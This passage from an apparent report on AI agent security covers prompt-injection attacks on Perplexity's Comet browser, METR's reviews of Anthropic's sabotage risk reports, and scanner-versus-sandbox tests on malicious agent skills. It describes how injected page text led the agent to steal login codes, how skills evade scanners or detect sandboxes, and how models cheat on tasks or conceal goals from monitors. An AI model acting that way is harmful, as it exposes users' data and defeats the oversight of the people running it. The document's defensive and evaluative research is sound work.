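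Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, explain that when a user asked Comet to summarize a page, it passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request. In their demonstration, an attacker hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked for a summary of the discussion, the assistant, with no further input, looked up the user's e-mail address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the account.

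This attacker needed to control less than the one in the April audit, who controlled a whole web page and a server to receive the mail. Anyone who can comment on a popular site could have carried out Brave's attack. The attack also sent the stolen data out through Reddit, so blocking unfamiliar web addresses would not have stopped it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Trail of Bits audits Comet |
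| July 2025 | Perplexity launches Comet |
| 25 July | Brave reports its finding |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete |
| 13 August | Brave tests again, and the flaw appears to be fixed |
| 20 August | Brave publishes, and later adds that Perplexity has still not fully fixed the problem |
| November 2025 | Perplexity publishes *BrowseSafe* |
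| February 2026 | Trail of Bits publishes its account of the audit |

Polley's statement and Brave's finding can both be true, because Perplexity may have blocked the April exploits but left other ways to make the agent follow a page's instructions. Trail of Bits reports no retest, so its account leaves open whether the original exploits still worked in July. Brave's work does show that the general weakness, an agent that follows instructions in the text it is summarising, remained after the launch. The second recommendation addresses this weakness, but Trail of Bits does not say whether Perplexity received that advice in April 2025 or only when it was made public.

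Others soon found further weaknesses. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reported in October that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links, and that Perplexity had raised its initial rating of the problem. Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) relayed a finding by the security company LayerX that instructions could be placed in a link's web address. When someone clicked the link, the assistant received instructions to consult its memory and connected services, such as e-mail. A classifier that scans only what tools return would probably miss these instructions, because they arrive with the click.

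### Predicting the theft from a description

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", published a simple test for this danger on 16 June 2025, some weeks before Comet's launch. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A stranger whose text reaches such an agent may be able to make it send them the private data. This theft fails if any of the three is missing.

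Meta, the owner of Facebook, turned the idea into a design rule that October. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to have at most two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes things or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must not act without supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data, so it also covers an agent that a stranger tricks into deleting files or buying something.

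A reader can apply both tests to a description of Comet. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks* describes the browser's assistant, which runs on remote servers, is on by default, can use the browsing history and logged-in sessions, and carries out tasks involving navigation, e-mail, shopping and files.

Comet is exposed to untrusted content because it summarises web pages, which can contain text written by strangers. It also has access to private data, because it can open the user's mailbox in a logged-in session. It can send stolen data out by e-mail, or just by opening a page, since the agent can include the data in the web address it requests. Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request can leak data in this way.

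Comet therefore fails both tests. Willison's predicts that a web page could get the agent to steal private data, and under Meta's rule the agent should not work unsupervised. The two demonstrated attacks fit the prediction:

| Ingredient | Attack by Trail of Bits | Attack by Brave |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | A page that the attacker controls | A comment on Reddit |
| Private data | Gmail messages | An e-mail address and a login code from Gmail |
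| Way out | A request to the attacker's server | A reply to the comment |

Willison's test was available before the launch, and a careful buyer could have used it on the first day. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025), a brief comment published in August on Brave's post, called the discovery of such holes unsurprising. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Agent Security Risks* also finds all three ingredients in Perplexity's default configuration, but it was written with knowledge of *BrowseSafe*, and applying a test after the event is easy.

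The description does not show whether an attack would work, because it would be just as accurate if Perplexity had somehow trained a model that ignored every injection. It also does not show how often attacks succeed, or that a warning with spelling mistakes works better than one without.

The description also omits the attack route, mentioning neither Reddit comments nor instructions in links. Better documents would help here. A full list of the model's inputs would have included the web address, which LayerX exploited. A document explaining how Comet combined a page with the user's request could have revealed that it did not separate the two, the flaw Brave found. Perplexity's engineers presumably had this information, but an outside reviewer would have had to ask for it.

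### Do the rules condemn every useful agent?

An e-mail assistant reads strangers' messages, has access to the mailbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties, as do many other agents that people want. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks few people appreciate how much the trifecta restricts the use of agents. Li and colleagues observe that agents often need broad capabilities to be useful at all. A test that nearly every product fails can't help a buyer choose between products, and developers may learn to ignore it.

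Asking a person to approve each action doesn't fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues warn that frequent requests wear people down, and Meta concedes that users may approve blindly. Meta also concedes that some popular uses, such as agents working in the background, will be hard to fit into its rule.

The best reply is that Meta's rule applies to each session, not to the whole product. Both the April exploits and Brave's attack began when a user asked for a summary. A summary requires the text of the page, but not access to the user's mailbox or the ability to open other sites. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser should have such abilities when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. If Comet had withheld them during summaries, an injection could still have falsified the summary or added a phishing link, but it could not have fetched the mail. The user could still have asked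 the assistant to book a flight in a separate session.

Meta gives similar examples. A research assistant can browse freely in an isolated browser that contains none of the user's logins. An agent can also read the web first, then lose its connection to the outside before it opens private files. Almost every agent fails the rule at first, but the rule is still useful if it makes designers look for divisions like these.

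The warnings also have a good record. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since 2023. But he collected successful attacks, so the list doesn't show how many agents with all three properties withstood serious testing. The rules help locate a danger, but ranking products by it requires attack testing.

A developer whose agent keeps all three properties and runs unsupervised must rely on the model and its filters to stop injections. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by web security standards. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) also argues that even very low failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to e-mail or banking. Attackers who adapt to the defenses raise these failure rates.

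Filters also raise false alarms, and because hostile pages are rare, most of even a good filter's alarms can be false. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Perplexity, gives some evidence from real use. Over about a year, a classifier in a deployed browser agent flagged roughly 603,000 pages. The researchers added other suspicious pages, removed duplicates and had three language models vote on the rest. The models found an injection in only 58,036 pages, so by that standard at most about one flagged page in ten contained an attack. Interrupting the user at every flag would have been intolerable. Still, the researchers built more than 32,000 test cases from injections on live websites, so the danger exists outside security firms' demonstrations. Some models could detect an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while carrying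 out a task.

Some tasks need all three properties, such as answering a customer's e-mail with details from an account. For these, Li and colleagues recommend at least one layer of ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces, for example by restricting which tools the agent can use or how often it can move money. They also discuss CaMeL, a research design in which one model plans from the user's request alone while a second reads the untrusted text but cannot change the plan. CaMeL requires developers to define the legitimate sequences of actions in advance, which is feasible for answering routine customer e-mails but much harder for a browser that accepts any request.

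## Anthropic's risk reports: what outside reviewers found by reading

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes risk reports arguing that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. These reports cover harm caused by the model itself, not by outside attackers, so they contain little about prompt injection or stolen data. They are useful for security assessment because of how outsiders checked them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published reviews in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Each time, Anthropic gave METR material that the public did not get.

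### A practice run with Claude Opus 4

Once Anthropic's models pass a certain level of capability, its safety policy commits the company to write a full argument about the danger of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. None of its models had passed that level by the summer of 2025, but *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice run with Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called it a risk report because they wanted to set out how much risk existed without claiming that it was below a fixed limit.

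Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean actions that a model takes by itself, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic's argument relied on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

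For each claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It graded each fault as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for faults likely to change the report's main conclusion. Without such grades, a reader can't tell whether a long list of faults defeats an argument or only weakens it.

METR received the unredacted report and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also received sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

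It then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought. A model trained with such penalties might learn to leave those passages out, so anyone reading its reasoning would see nothing wrong.

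Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Document review worked well here, since a written question was enough to uncover the company's mistake about its own model. Running the model might never have revealed the mistake, because the model's visible reasoning could be misleading.

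METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview, which showed no substantial inconsistency but isn't much of a check. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which may do more to discourage false ones because many employees would recognize them.

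METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and found the report's evidence, taken together, rigorous enough to support that conclusion. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant faults and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor faults, partly because Anthropic had since improved the report.

One of the three significant faults was in Anthropic's argument that if Opus 4 were deceptive, it would have to work out its deception in writing, where monitors could catch it. METR thought a model could learn in training to conceal a harmful goal without ever writing about it. Another fault was that Anthropic treated some kinds of sabotage as too complex for the model without explaining how it had judged their complexity. METR pointed out that current models might be capable of such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

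Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews but did not accept every concern. They say the exercise led to changes in Anthropic's training practices that should make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

### Judging the redactions

Readers of a redacted report have to trust that the missing passages don't hide a flaw in the argument. METR could compare the full text with the public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, and whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's. It also considered whether any missing passage was material to its own disagreements with the report.

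The October redactions were small and covered technical details of how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR found them justified, but it asked the company to summarise some of the missing information on how the models differed in capability, because METR's own agreement depended on that information. Anthropic then stated in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power used for training and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The estimate and the details stayed redacted, which METR thought appropriate.

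For its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Technical employees could still read the full version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses all five redacted passages. The reviewers found that one of the four passages withheld to protect "intellectual property" contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. They would have added "operational security" to the reason for the fifth, which Anthropic had withheld for public safety. They also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. None of this affected their conclusions much, but outsiders could not have learned it from the public text.

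However, this kind of check covers only text that Anthropic wrote into a report and then removed, so a company could pass it by leaving an awkward fact out of the draft. METR notes that Anthropic told it various things in private that are not in the report, and that it did not judge whether they should be. The section that METR reviewed in May had no redactions, even though Anthropic's argument there relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see.

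### Agreement with two major objections

For the March review, METR received the five redacted passages, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 helping to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections to the argument.

The first concerned Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, which relied heavily on artificial scenarios. A model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than in ordinary use. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and how much difference it made. METR's own tests had given it reason for doubt. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for its predecessor, Opus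 4.5. The comparison is rough because the two sets of measurements used different software and different checks for cheating. Because METR's staff had already tested these models, its reviews were never based on reading alone.

The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

By questioning Anthropic, METR also learned of a problem that no reader could have found in the report. Anthropic had published a worrying score for how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It privately told METR that the experiments had methodological issues and that the true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments. This was sensible, because even a correction in Anthropic's favour is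 evidence about how carefully it produced its other figures.

### One survey, read twice

By early 2026, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show its limits. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to argue that the model could not take over the work of AI research. On the key question, it reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

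In March, METR had Anthropic's account in the system card, which disclosed that five people had at first answered differently. Three had thought it likely, and two had thought it already possible. METR objected that "0 of 16" overstated the result and that the five might have felt pressure to change their answers when Anthropic followed up with them. But it accepted that all five had changed their answers.

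METR returned to the same survey in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers only the section of a broader report that deals with the risk of a catastrophe if a model automated research and development in AI or another field. This time Anthropic supplied the survey's questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up.

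In the survey questions, the lowest likelihood available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have looked just as reassuring if every respondent had thought the chance was 40%. The wording was also leading. Staff could tell from it that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "below 1%".

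The follow-up details showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had repeated the mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their minds. Its reviewers were experienced, had access to unredacted text, and had criticised the survey, but they missed the error because they were working from a summary of the survey.

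The argument had other flaws that better survey questions would not have fixed. METR pointed out that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. Research could speed up enormously if models did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no argument for its assumption that the danger would appear in AI research earlier than in other fields.

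METR therefore found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, mainly its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field during months of public use.

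METR agreed with Anthropic three times, but its view of the evidence changed. In October it thought the report's evidence was good enough, whereas in May it thought the section's conclusion was right but the evidence was too weak. The comparison isn't perfect, since the October review covered a whole report and the May review only a single section. The likely reason for the change is that Opus 4 still failed at many long tasks, which made it easier to argue that the model was safe, and that argument gets weaker with each more capable model.

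The conclusion depended on months of uneventful public use. That evidence can reassure a reviewer in May, but it doesn't exist yet when someone is deciding whether to release a model. METR similarly acknowledged in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks.

### Reviewing a case and building one

METR distinguishes its reviews of Anthropic's reports from independent assessments. A reviewer criticises the evidence and arguments the developer presents, while an independent assessor builds its own case for how dangerous the system is. The difference matters most for threats the developer never considered. A reviewer can object that one is missing, as METR did about acceleration short of full automation, but the review still starts from what the developer chose to discuss.

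METR attempted an independent assessment in its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the team had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It also used six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges and public evidence. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says its broad access let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This is METR's own judgement in a document written for its supporters, but the wider access is a good reason to take it seriously.

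Independent assessments cost far more than reviews and still depend on what companies disclose, but reviews depend on it more. For example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model, and it has acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many claims. It does not think its current methods would work against a developer who tried to game them.

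The developer also has power over what gets published. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before publication. In 2025 the two sides had only an informal understanding that this check would not extend to METR's conclusions about risk. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication. It never did, and the only change came in March, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about the model's training. METR was also free to tell people that a review was under way, so they would have noticed a veto. METR apparently did not soften its criticism, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish has some reason to, so METR is right to want Anthropic's power limited to redactions in future.

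Whether an outside review happens can also depend on the company. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not.

Even a thorough reading can miss vulnerabilities. A METR researcher later spent three weeks testing monitoring systems described in one of the reports and found several.

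### When only public documents are left

Few evaluators will ever get unredacted reports or answers to two dozen questions. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) worked from public information. They chose 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Comet, and looked for 45 pieces of information about each in documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations. They ran no attacks or other experiments. A second person checked every entry, and each company had four weeks to correct the entries for its agents. Companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

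They found nothing for 227 of the Index's 1,350 entries. More than half of these gaps (135) were in safety, which accounted for only 240 entries.

| Finding in public documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

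Some companies disclosed little more than that a test had taken place. HubSpot, which sells business software, reported that a security firm had carried out penetration testing of its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the firm found nothing or broke in easily.

The Index covers products, whereas *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers the companies that develop the underlying models. It scores each company's disclosures on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Several concern security, such as measures against model theft, a process for reporting vulnerabilities, protection for researchers who test in good faith, and the reporting of security incidents. Wan, Klyman and colleagues asked 23 companies for a report on their practices. Seven sent one, and the team compiled the information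 itself for six others.

The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies often published evaluations of their models' risks, but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on some of the questions.

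The fall of 18 points overstates the decline in disclosure, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the previous indicators unchanged and made many of the others stricter, and fewer companies sent in reports. But part of the fall is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

Neither index measures security. A company earns the point for theft prevention by disclosing its measures, so a company that honestly describes poor protections can outscore one that keeps excellent protections secret.

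### Should silence count against a developer?

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they confirmed that something was absent. This distinction matters for the Comet browser, for which they found no third-party testing. Trail of Bits had audited Comet before its launch but published its account only after the Index's cut-off date at the end of 2025, so it would have been wrong to read "None found" as "never tested". Even a reader who correctly assumed that a serious company would have tested its browser had no reason to feel safe, since Brave found a serious security flaw in Comet soon after the launch.

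Silence is evidence only to the extent that we would otherwise expect to hear something. METR could reasonably give weight to the lack of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a science, because so many people were using the model that someone would probably have noticed. Nobody outside a company would notice whether it has a rule on who may copy its digital keys, so silence about that rule is very weak evidence. Silence about outside testing is stronger evidence than silence about such a rule, but weaker than the silence METR relied on. A company with a good result usually wants customers to know about it, but even a company that is pleased with its audit may not publish it for months, as happened with Comet.

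Companies can also have innocent reasons for not publishing. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. Staufer and colleagues found safety frameworks for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, but warned that the others may have frameworks that are not publicly documented.

Other excuses are weaker. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, yet another company told Wan and colleagues that this sort of transparency did not suit such firms. IBM also disclosed six things that no other company did, and once one firm has published something without apparent harm, its competitors can't easily claim that publishing it is impossible.

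The best argument for counting silence against developers is that evaluators who penalise admitted weaknesses but excuse silence encourage developers to disclose less. Anthropic published its staff survey, including the five awkward answers, and received two rounds of detailed criticism for it. A company that publishes nothing gives its critics nothing to examine. Selective silence is especially suspicious. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the agents had published capability scores but often no safety scores, although a company able to measure one could presumably measure the other.

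When no one has described a control, an evaluator can rarely conclude that it is missing, but shouldn't rely on it either. If a hospital wants to connect an agent to patient records and can't find out whether the vendor restricts access to them, it should plan as though the vendor doesn't, until the vendor proves otherwise. An evaluator can treat a marked redaction differently if an independent reviewer has read the missing text and confirms that it doesn't change the argument.

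An evaluator learns more from a company's refusal to answer a direct question than from information missing from its website, because a company that refuses hasn't simply overlooked the matter. But getting a reply is difficult. The hospital can buy from another company, and some regulators can demand documents by law, but academic researchers can do neither, and most of the companies they wrote to for the Agent Index never answered.

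## Add-ons for AI agents: reading the files against running them

Outsiders can rarely compare an AI company's account of its controls with the system itself. They often can for add-ons to AI agents, because developers publish many thousands of them with the code included. Researchers have used this code to count how often descriptions of add-ons are wrong, and to compare how many malicious add-ons they catch by reading the files with how many they catch by running them. These experiments are the closest thing to a measured comparison of document review and attack testing. But a program reads the files, so the experiments measure static scanning more than document review.

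### Skills and MCP servers

An agent skill is a package that shows an agent how to do a particular job. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for reviewing code. Its main file contains a name, phrases that should trigger the skill, the permissions it needs, and three steps: read the source files, run an included script on each one, and write a report. At first the agent loads only the name and other brief details. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs the script when the instructions call for it.

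Anthropic released the skill format as an open standard in October 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's coding agents also support it. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *MalSkillBench* that a single marketplace hosts over 1.6 million skills. Liu and colleagues warn that once users approve a skill, it can read and write files, download programs and open network connections without further approval. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated the danger with a skill that was supposed to make GIFs but could also install ransomware.

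The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for example a weather lookup or a database search. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts work together. The agent's software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model picks a tool, and the software calls it on the server and returns the result to the model.

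The model never sees the tool's code, so it relies on the description. When several servers offered the same function, the model chose the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. Yet anyone can publish a server, and descriptions are often carelessly written. Wang and colleagues found wrong explanations of a tool's inputs on 3,449 of the 10,831 servers they studied.

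### Descriptions that don't match the code

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers with the tools' code. They call a tool inconsistent if it does something other than what its description states, or if running it has a side effect that the description leaves out. A warning about a side effect that never happens doesn't count against a tool.

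They distinguish seven types, which they illustrate with an imaginary tool for finding files:

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Searches local files | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Searches local and cloud files | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Searches local files | Deletes a local file |
| Ambiguous function | "Processes" local files | Searches them by name |
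| Heavy use of resources | Searches local files | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| Change of state | Searches local files | Also changes who may access the folder |
| Data leak | Searches local files | Also uploads the search term |

In a harmless example from a real server, the code for a local weather forecast tool looks up exchange rates instead. An agent that uses it gets the wrong kind of answer, and the user will probably notice. A more worrying example is a tool for placing orders on a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order, but the code sends the order straight away. A reviewer who read only the documents would record an approval step that doesn't exist.

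Shi and colleagues found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the total. Another 2,170 tools had no description, and excluding them raises the share to 11.2%. Just over a third of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool.

Most of these cases don't look malicious. Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35%, and Shi and colleagues suspect that many developers described features they hoped to build. Undisclosed side effects made up about a quarter of the cases. About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, so a reviewer who finds one false description has good reason to check everything else from the same developer.

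Their checker reads a tool's code without running it. It gives a language model the tool's description, its main function, the other functions it calls and any sensitive operations. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When they asked the model whether description and code were consistent, it found only 47% of the inconsistencies in a sample of 400 real tools. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about one alarm in five was false. They therefore asked both questions and used a third query to resolve disagreements. In the sample, this found 97% of the inconsistencies, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

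The 97% is probably too high. Half the sample came from tools the checker had passed and half from tools it had flagged, although it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. Among the 200 passed tools, people found five real inconsistencies. At that rate, the checker missed nearly 400 in the full collection, so it found about 83% of the total, and the true share of inconsistent tools is nearer 13% than 11%. Five cases are few to base an estimate on, but a sample split this way will usually overstate the share of inconsistencies a checker finds.

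Reading the code alone would not have been enough either. Bandit, a standard scanner for insecure Python code, flagged only 34 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, and Semgrep, a similar scanner, flagged five. These scanners look for insecure code, not for mismatches between a tool's code and its description. Code that uploads a document can be well written, and the problem appears only when someone compares it with a description of the tool as purely local.

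### What scanners catch and miss

Someone can write a skill to mislead its user, and several teams have built collections of malicious skills to see how many a scanner catches. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) contains 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. In each, a user makes an ordinary request, such as editing a document, and the agent has a skill installed for the job. In the malicious tasks, the skill also does something harmful.

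Before running anything, Zhuang and colleagues scanned the skills' files. The best third-party scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks and 4 of the 50 harmless ones. Two scanners that search for suspicious patterns without a language model flagged 26 and 31. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged none. The team also gave the files to a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, with a prompt the team wrote, and it flagged 80 of the malicious tasks and 2 of the harmless ones.

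"Static scanning" covers tools of very different quality. A scanner that looks for known commands misses a harmful instruction in ordinary English, while a language model can consider what would happen if an agent followed it. But the score of 80 may overstate how well the model would do on other attacks. Zhuang and colleagues constructed 81 of the 91 malicious tasks, and they used expert analysis of plausible attacks as a partial basis for both the attack methods and the model's prompt, so the prompt was well suited to these tasks.

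*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) investigates where scanning without a language model stops working. Its scanner gives each skill a risk score based on five kinds of evidence, including dangerous commands, unusual-looking data, and code that reads a password and then sends something over the network. The team tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones they made themselves.

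The scanner caught 93% of the skills that stole data. It caught 42% of those that relied on prompt injection, and the ones it caught also happened to contain blocks of code. It caught none of those that destroyed files on the user's computer, because they used the same commands as a legitimate clean-up script. Whether deleting a folder is an attack depends on which folder it is and whether the user wanted it deleted, and the command doesn't show either.

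The two low figures come from small samples of 12 prompt injections and 11 destructive skills. A scanner that catches one destructive skill in five on average would still miss all 11 about 9% of the time. But the zero for destructive skills is more believable than the sample size suggests, because Chen and colleagues can explain it by the absence of all five kinds of evidence.

They also scanned the instruction files of 138,133 published skills, at 142 a second, and the scanner flagged 2,414. The highest-scoring skills they looked through were mostly legitimate security tools, such as skills for penetration testing, which contain dangerous commands for good reasons.

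Different scanners often disagree about the same skill. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills and found low agreement. The overlap was often one-sided, so most of one scanner's flags might also appear among another's, but not the reverse. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) covers 67,453 skills and three scanners, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since one scanner may look for malware in the enclosed code while another looks for risky instructions. But a buyer learns very little from hearing that a skill "passed a security scan" unless they know which scan it was.

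### A scanner against a sandbox

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly compared scanning skills with running them. They built a sandbox, a closed-off environment where an agent can use a suspicious skill without doing real damage. When the agent opens a sensitive file, such as a stored password, the sandbox supplies a harmless marker instead and records where it goes. The sandbox raises an alarm if data from the marker is being sent to an unapproved address, or if the skill makes changes outside permitted folders or installs a program from an untrusted source.

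Following the marker keeps false alarms down by showing whether a skill's access to a sensitive file and its network use are connected, which is the sign of theft. Without it, the sandbox caught almost as many malicious skills, but its false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%, because many legitimate skills open a sensitive file or use the network.

Ji and colleagues tested the sandbox on a benchmark of 150 constructed malicious skills and on 622 real ones. They made two disguised versions of every skill that behaved the same but looked different to a scanner. They mainly compared the sandbox with a widely used scanner from Cisco, the network equipment company.

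| Test | Cisco's scanner | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, undisguised | 64% caught | 98% caught |
| Benchmark, two disguises | 5% and 24% | 97% and 95% |
| Real skills, undisguised | 99% | 88% |
| Real skills, two disguises | 10% and 10% | 84% and 91% |
| Harmless skills, all versions | 11% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
| Average time per skill | 21 seconds | 153 seconds |

Ji and colleagues emphasise the drop in the scanner's detection rate from 99% to 10%, while the sandbox averaged 97% on the benchmark and 87% on the real skills. But on real skills that nobody had disguised, the scanner missed only about one in seventy, compared with about one in eight for the sandbox. The scanner would have been the better choice for screening skills from attackers who don't disguise them, and it takes a seventh of the time.

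The weight to give the results for disguised add-ons depends on how many attackers will disguise theirs. The disguises were adaptive attacks on scanners, and Ji and colleagues tuned one of them against Cisco's scanner. They assumed that the attacker could read the scanner's rules, which is realistic because the rules are public. Once somebody has automated a disguise, others can use it with little effort, so the 99% is unlikely to last.

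The comparison was still uneven, because none of the disguises was designed to defeat the sandbox. Ji and colleagues also tried a third form of evasion, from another team, and the sandbox caught 89% of those skills, but that method was also designed to fool scanners. They acknowledge that a malicious skill could hide its malicious behavior whenever it detects a sandbox, as some ordinary malware does. The experiment therefore shows that running a skill defeats tricks aimed at scanners that read its files, but not how the sandbox would perform against someone who had studied it as closely as Ji and colleagues studied the scanner.

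Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, may have made the fairest comparison, because they used the same language model throughout and changed only the evidence it saw. The model assessed 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills and was scored by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model both catches most malicious skills and raises few false alarms. It scored 0.70 when given only the contents of the skill, 0.85 when also given a record of what happened in a sandbox, and 0.89 when given a scanner's findings as well. With all three, it caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 harmless ones.

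The record of a run helped more than the scanner did, but some of the improvement came from better reading of the skill's files. The sandbox blocked dangerous actions, so the record often showed only that the agent had come across a harmful step and skipped it. Truong-Le and colleagues don't count an agent's remark that it refused to send passwords as evidence. They trace the remark back to the files and count the instruction to send passwords, if they find one there. In such cases, the run helped by showing which sentence in the files to check.

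### Attacks that never start

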